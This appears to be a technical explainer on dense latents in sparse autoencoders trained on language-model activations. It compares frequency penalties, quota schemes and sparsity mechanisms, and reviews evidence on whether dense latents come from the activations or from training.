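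Gemma Scope 2 also uses a version of the Matryoshka loss, which should keep general latents firing where specialised ones could take over. The frequency penalty works against this for the most common concepts. Smith and colleagues had listed combining the two as something they hadn't tried, and the paper on the release doesn't report the separate effect of each on the histogram. The Matryoshka loss may limit how far absorption can satisfy the penalty, but this is a guess.

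In SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the more frequent latents were still slightly harder to explain after those with firing frequencies above 10% were removed. This result came from a different test, in which a language model had to classify whether a latent fired on each passage. If the link between frequency and interpretability is real, it isn't confined to the latents that researchers call dense, and 10% is a convenient cutoff rather than a natural boundary.

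### Quotas instead of prices

Under a frequency penalty, a latent can stay dense if it reduces the reconstruction error enough. In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice SAEs (2024), the researcher fixes the histogram before training by setting how many tokens per batch each latent fires on, so a latent cannot exceed its quota however much that would reduce the error.

Ayonrinde gets the quotas from a Zipf curve, in which the latent of rank i receives a number of tokens proportional to

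1/(i + β)^α

For GPT-2, Ayonrinde fitted α ≈ 1.0 and β ≈ 6.8 to the frequencies of an existing SAE. With these values, in an SAE with 6,144 latents, of which 0.8% are active on the average token, as in his experiments, the first latent would fire on 94% of tokens, the hundredth on 7% and the last on 0.12%. His quotas would therefore require 66 dense latents, the kind that DeepMind's penalty removes.

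Equal quotas did worse in his tests, although they are attractive in theory because each firing then carries the most information about the token. The same property counts against them under the description-length argument, because the arrangement with the most informative firings also takes the most bits to record.

Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs, even with 34 million latents. This is largely because each latent must fill its quota whether or not its concept is present. In the example with 6,144 latents, the rarest latent receives about two of the 1,536 tokens in each of his batches. If its concept appears once in a million tokens, nearly all its firings will be false. Batch size also limits how many latents can fire. For every latent to fire at least once per batch, the batch must contain at least M/L0 tokens, which is 340,000 for 34 million latents and an L0 of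 100. Ayonrinde therefore recommends batches large enough for each latent to fire every few batches.

He also offers a softer method for the rare end of the histogram. It treats latents as dying if they are among the rarest quarter and fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. An extra loss then trains these latents to reconstruct the remaining error, as AuxK does for dead ones. Because this moves the left edge of the histogram towards the curve, a good Zipf fit after such training is weak evidence about the language model. *SynthSAEBench* has a related limitation, because its default settings give the artificial features Zipf-distributed firing probabilities, though with a smaller exponent of 0.5.

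### Other targets, old and new

The idea of controlling each unit's frequency is older than the use of SAEs on language models. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes a common alternative to the L1 penalty, which pulls the average activation of each hidden unit towards a target ρ. It measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) adds it up over all hidden units. If we apply it to firing frequencies, the cost of one latent is

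ρ ln(ρ/p) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − p))

This penalty is zero when p equals ρ and grows in both directions. With ρ = 0.00076, the mean frequency of an SAE with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, the penalty is 0.69 for a latent that fires on half of all tokens. It is only 0.004 for a latent that fires once in a million tokens, but it rises very steeply and without limit as p approaches zero. The penalty therefore strongly discourages dead latents as well as dense ones. Like the squared-frequency penalty, it favors a histogram with a single spike, which poorly matches features whose true frequencies differ by several powers of ten.

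*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which uses TopK SAEs to remove language information from a multilingual search system, penalizes only latents that fire too rarely. Its loss is the average squared amount by which the latents' estimated frequencies fall below a minimum target. To get a usable gradient, it replaces the sharp step between firing and not firing with a smooth curve. Latents above the minimum add nothing to the loss, however often they fire, so the loss raises frequencies at the left end of the histogram and has no direct effect on the right.

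*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) penalizes each latent for spreading its activity over many tokens. If z is the list of one latent's values on n tokens, measured from an offset that the latent learns, the penalty is

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 0 if the latent is active on a single token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. Multiplying all the values by the same number changes nothing, so the penalty causes no shrinkage.

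For a latent that has the same value on a fraction p of the tokens and is at its offset on the rest, this penalty is about √p when n is large. It still rises with frequency, but each additional firing adds less than the one before, whereas under DeepMind's penalty each adds more. One latent that fires on 50% of tokens has a penalty of 0.71, while ten latents that each fire on 5% have a total penalty of 2.2. So although the penalty pushes each latent to be selective, in this simplified case splitting a dense latent into ten sparser ones makes the total penalty about three times as large.

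## Are dense latents made by the method or present in the activations?

A frequency penalty can remove nearly all dense latents, but whether removing them is desirable depends on where they come from. SAE training might create them, for example by converging to a poor solution. Or the language model's activations might vary along certain directions on most tokens, and an accurate SAE would then have to reproduce that variation somehow.

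Gao and colleagues suggested the first explanation for some of the dense latents in their GPT-2 SAEs. Among the ten densest latents, they often found two with almost opposite decoder directions, and the one that fired less often always seemed uninterpretable. They conjectured that these pairs are "symptoms of optimization failure", with one latent firing when it shouldn't and the other firing to cancel it out.

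The two explanations predict different results when researchers change one part of the setup:

| Change | If training creates dense latents | If the activations require them |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed (different initial weights) | Dense latents point in unrelated directions | Dense latents cover the same directions |
| New sparsity mechanism | Dense latents may vanish with nothing in their place | Some latents still cover those directions, perhaps at other frequencies |
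| Those directions removed from the activations | New dense latents form elsewhere | Few or no dense latents form |

Both explanations could be partly right. The activations could determine which directions the latents need to cover, while the method determines how many latents cover them and how often each one fires.

### Removing the dense directions

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests the last prediction on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's final layer. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on a billion tokens of web text. For each width, they did the following:

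1. They picked out the dense latents, using the usual 10% cutoff, and found the subspace that these latents span, meaning everything that combinations of their directions can reach.
2. They removed the part of every activation that lies in this subspace.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an equal number of latents that were not dense.

At both widths, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had virtually no dense latents, while the control SAE still had them. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so the new SAE presumably had as many firings to distribute as the old one. The firings that had gone to dense latents went to other latents, hardly any of which became dense. This is strong evidence against the idea that an SAE produces dense latents whatever its input. The number of dense latents also leveled off within about 100,000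 training steps, so longer training would probably not have removed them.

However, the control matches only the number of latents, not the amount of variance removed. Dense directions probably account for much more of the activations' variance than the same number of sparse ones, so the two new SAEs were trained on quite different tasks. A stricter control would remove enough sparse directions to match the share of variance removed with the dense ones.

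The test also can't distinguish a dense signal in the model from a mixture of sparse ones. Suppose 50 unrelated concepts each appear independently on 1% of tokens, and their directions share a small component. At least one concept is present on about 39% of tokens, so a latent pointing in the shared direction could be dense even though no single concept is. Removing that direction would remove the dense latent in this case too. The researchers suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

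### What do dense latents respond to?

If a dense latent tracks something that matters on most tokens, it is more likely to be a real signal than a mixture. The same researchers therefore examined the dense latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, which have 16,384 latents per layer, and identified six classes:

| Class | Test | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, position in the text at all depths |
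| Context-binding | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | More than a fifth of the encoder row's length lies in ten directions that barely affect the next-token scores | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
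| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Usually one opposite pair |

The position latents are the easiest to accept as real signals. To predict a full stop, a model must track how far it is into a sentence, and this applies at every token. Some of these latents track position within a paragraph, and they did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to track more than formatting.

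The context-binding latents fire on long stretches of text, but on different subjects in different texts. In one document, a latent fired on facts about casinos and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another, one of the same two latents fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers pushed its activations towards one latent or the other as it continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's earlier firings the continuation resembled.

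For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the example firings came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. Part of that gap is expected, because a continuation usually resembles the text it continues. Steering provides better evidence, since it often switched the judge's answer from one latent to the other as intended. This suggests that the model uses such directions to track the current subject, though the researchers don't claim to have proved it.

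Nullspace latents show how the SAE's training objective can affect which latents become dense. They are named for the directions that the unembedding, the model's final step from activations to token scores, maps to almost zero. These directions account for much of the activation's length, so an SAE trained on reconstruction error has to reproduce them even though they have little direct effect on the prediction. Some still affect it indirectly. When the researchers removed one pair of latents with opposite directions, the model's predictions became more concentrated on a few tokens. This effect was much smaller when they froze the scale used to normalize activations, so the model apparently uses this direction to adjust its confidence through that scale.

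At layer 25, 0.4% of latents met the nullspace test. Three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Another 21 dense latents, or 20%, were in the alphabet class, which implies that the layer had about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the SAE's latents.

The researchers explained less than half of the dense latents across all layers. The two classes at layer 25 cover up to 60% of that layer's dense latents, so the explained share must be lower in some other layers. Some of the classes are also loosely defined. A latent with a fifth of its encoder row's length in the ten nullspace directions still has 96% of its squared length elsewhere, and the principal-component latents have no clear meaning. The classification makes it unlikely that dense latents are all noise, but most of them could still be mixtures.

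### Why does one direction get two latents?

The researchers also found that dense latents usually come in opposite pairs. To measure this, they gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

where e is a latent's encoder row and d is its decoder direction. If another latent has cosines of −0.95 and −0.98 with latent i, their product is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers checked that high scores came only from opposite ones. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in several layers, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma 2 2B.

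*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, also reports that most dense latents never fire on the same token as their opposite. This finding is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' conjecture, because one latent can cancel another's firing only if both fire on the same token. The conjecture could still hold for some pairs in their GPT-2 SAEs, for which they reported only decoder similarity.

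A simpler explanation is that the two latents represent opposite ends of one direction. A latent's value can't be negative, so each latent can push the reconstruction only one way from the bias. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of sentiment, which can be positive or negative. An SAE with non-negative latents must either split such a concept between two opposite directions or lose one side of it.

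The table assumes a direction along which the activation's projection z has a standard normal distribution. Two latents point in opposite ways along this direction. One fires with value z when z is above a threshold, and the other fires with value −z when z is below minus the threshold. The last two columns show what would happen if a single latent could take both signs, and how much of the squared error along the direction remains in either case.

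| Threshold | Frequency of each latent in the pair | Frequency of one signed latent | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 62% | 3% |
| 1 | 16% | 32% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 13% | 48% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.6% | 74% |

The activations are the same in every row, but an SAE has two dense latents for this direction at a threshold of 0.5 and none at a threshold of 2. The number of dense latents therefore depends on the threshold as well as the direction. Both latents fall below the 10% cutoff once the threshold exceeds about 1.28, but more than a third of the error then remains, and other latents must reduce it for the SAE to stay accurate.

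### When is a pair the best solution?

An SAE could also represent the whole direction with one non-negative latent. If the SAE's decoder bias is −4 along the direction, a latent with the value z + 4 reconstructs z correctly on nearly every token, but it also fires on nearly all of them.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out when an L1 penalty favors two latents over one, for data that vary along a single line and an SAE whose encoder always finds the best latent values. When the penalty is small, the average latent value is the average distance between the data and the bias, so the best bias is the median, which minimizes that distance. If more than half of the data have the same minimum value, as with a concept that is usually absent, the median is that minimum and one latent covers everything above it. Otherwise, data lie on both sides of the median,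 and the best solution has two latents pointing in opposite directions.

In the normal example, the pair's values sum to 0.8 on average, while the single latent averages 4, so the L1 penalty is five times as large for the single latent. Dorrell's rule also implies that neither latent in a pair fires on more than half of tokens, because each covers only one side of the median. This agrees with the range of 10–50% that researchers often report for dense latents, but not with the JumpReLU latents that fire on almost every input in some public collections.

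The sparsity mechanism may explain those exceptions. An L0 penalty is the same for a value of 4 as for a value of 0.1. If λ is 0.01, the best threshold for the pair is 0.1, which gives a total error and penalty of 0.0095 per token. The total for the single latent is 0.0100, only about 5% higher, and this option uses one latent instead of two. An SAE with an L0 penalty might therefore easily end up with a latent that is always on, while an L1 penalty would strongly discourage it. This calculation applies only to the idealized direction above, and nobody appears to have checked whether it explains the latents in real SAEs.

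Allowing latents to take negative values directly tests the role of non-negativity. Dorrell reports that the opposite pairs disappear in SAEs with AbsoluteTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. Non-negativity therefore creates the pairs, even though the direction comes from the activations. But signed latents don't necessarily make a histogram look sparser. As the table shows, a signed latent fires twice as often as each latent in the pair it replaces. At a threshold of 1.5, two latents below the 10% cutoff would become one above it.

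They also don't always improve reconstruction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), switching from TopK to its signed version reduced the error by around 30–40% on some artificial data, but increased it on the language model Pythia-160M and on an image model. This differs from earlier results, possibly because of different training procedures. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a more flexible version in which each latent learns separate thresholds for positive and negative values, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

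### The same subspace, but different latents

In the workshop paper, SAEs trained with different seeds shared the dense subspace but not the individual latents within it. This suggests that the subspace comes from the activations, but that a particular dense latent may be only one of several equally good ways to describe it.

Sparsity normally helps to choose between such descriptions by favoring the one with fewer firings. Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles and each appears on 1% of tokens. With one latent per concept, an average of 0.02 latents fire per token. If the latents instead point halfway between the two directions, with others pointing the opposite way where necessary, each concept needs two firings and the average rises to 0.04.

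If two independent signals have standard normal distributions, two pairs of opposite latents with thresholds of 0.5 fire 1.23 times per token on average, however we rotate them within the plane. The initial weights can then decide which rotation the SAE learns. This supports a reader's suggestion, in the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, that dense latents could be the axes of a subspace. Interpreting each axis separately may be a mistake, because the directions of the axes may be arbitrary.

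Some individual dense latents do recur across SAEs. In GPT-2 SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained in different ways, the two densest latents always responded to late and early positions in a passage. They could be the two ends of one direction, though the researchers didn't report whether the latents' directions were opposite. The third densest always responded most strongly to the first token, and it fired on about 30% of tokens. The first position makes up only 1.6% of a 64-token passage, so about 95% of this latent's firings came from other positions. Most of those firings looked unrelated, and nobody could explain them.

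Dense subspaces are also similar across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found three groups of layers with similar dense subspaces: the first five, layers 10 to 22, and the last few. Subspaces spanned by randomly chosen sparse latents barely overlapped between layers. Since each layer's SAE was trained separately, the similarity is hard to explain as an accident of training.

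Latents in general, not only dense ones, often differ between seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents when trained with different seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with the same data in the same order, and counted a latent as found again if another SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. The table compares their results for SAEs with 16,384 latents:

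| Mechanism | L0 | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

The sparsity mechanism affects which latents recur, although the L1 SAE also reconstructs the activations less accurately. TopK and BatchTopK give almost identical results, so fixing the active count per token rather than per batch seems to make little difference to stability.

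These results are compatible with the workshop paper, where unstable latents in the TopK SAEs fired less often on average than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Those averages cover thousands of latents, few of which are dense, so some dense latents could still be unstable. About 1,600 latents were unstable, and together they produced about 2.9 firings per token, so at most about 28 of them could be dense, or seven if each fired on 40% of tokens.

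Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents from different seeds lie in similar subspaces, which have fewer effective dimensions than the subspaces of stable latents. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 80 features had generic directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs with different seeds found nearly all of the 80 again, but a feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. A recurring subspace with changing latents is therefore a sign that several directions share too few dimensions for training to settle on one set of latents. It does not by itself indicate density, because the features in the plane were not dense.

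They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and stable latents mostly disappeared. The recurrence in the trained model therefore depends on what the model has learned, and SAE training doesn't produce it from just any activations.

### Giving dense signals their own component

If the dense subspace belongs to the activations, we should be able to represent it without dense latents. Deng, Jin and colleagues tried this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, adding a small linear component alongside BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The component compresses each activation into 24 numbers and reconstructs part of the activation from them. These numbers don't have to be sparse, so the component can represent a signal that is present on every token.

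This reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84% and improved the SAEs' results on tests of how well their latents isolate known concepts. The language model and its activations had not changed, so the number of dense latents evidently depends on how the SAE can represent a dense signal. The signal was still present, but the new component now represented most of it. Because 24 signed numbers can represent as much as 48 non-negative latents in opposite pairs, it makes sense that such a small component could replace many dense latents.

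The component mainly captured the directions of greatest variance and a few entries with unusually large values. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* had already linked dense latents to directions of high variance. The longer study that introduced the six classes found a more limited connection. One pair of latents covered most of the direction with the greatest variance, but the other dense latents had little of their length in the top five directions. Deng and colleagues used 24 dimensions, so they could include many directions beyond those five.

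They also tested whether the model depends on what the component captured. Removing it multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 when they removed the 24 directions of greatest variance. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the topic of exam questions fell from 98.7% to chance. Some of this damage could come from giving the later layers an input unlike those in training, which removing a large part of any activation would do, rather than from losing particular information. The comparison with the high-variance directions helps to control for this, but the two subspaces are nearly identical geometrically, so the large difference in damage is hard to explain.

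### The missing tests

The evidence is strongest for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The six classes come from JumpReLU SAEs with one width and one sparsity level per layer. The removal test used layer 25, which is unusual because the number of dense latents is roughly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 but rises in the last two layers, where the model prepares its output. Many of the dense latents there concern the next token's first letter or the nullspace, so the result may not transfer to middle layers, where context-binding latents are more common.

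Nobody appears to have repeated the removal test on SAEs trained with an L1 or frequency penalty. If such an SAE had few dense latents to begin with, removing their subspace from its training data would be uninformative. A better test would take the dense subspace from a TopK SAE and measure how accurately the penalized SAE reconstructs the activations within it. If the reconstruction is good, researchers could look for the latents responsible and count how often they fire together or at different times. If it is poor, the penalty has removed the dense latents by leaving part of the activations unreconstructed.
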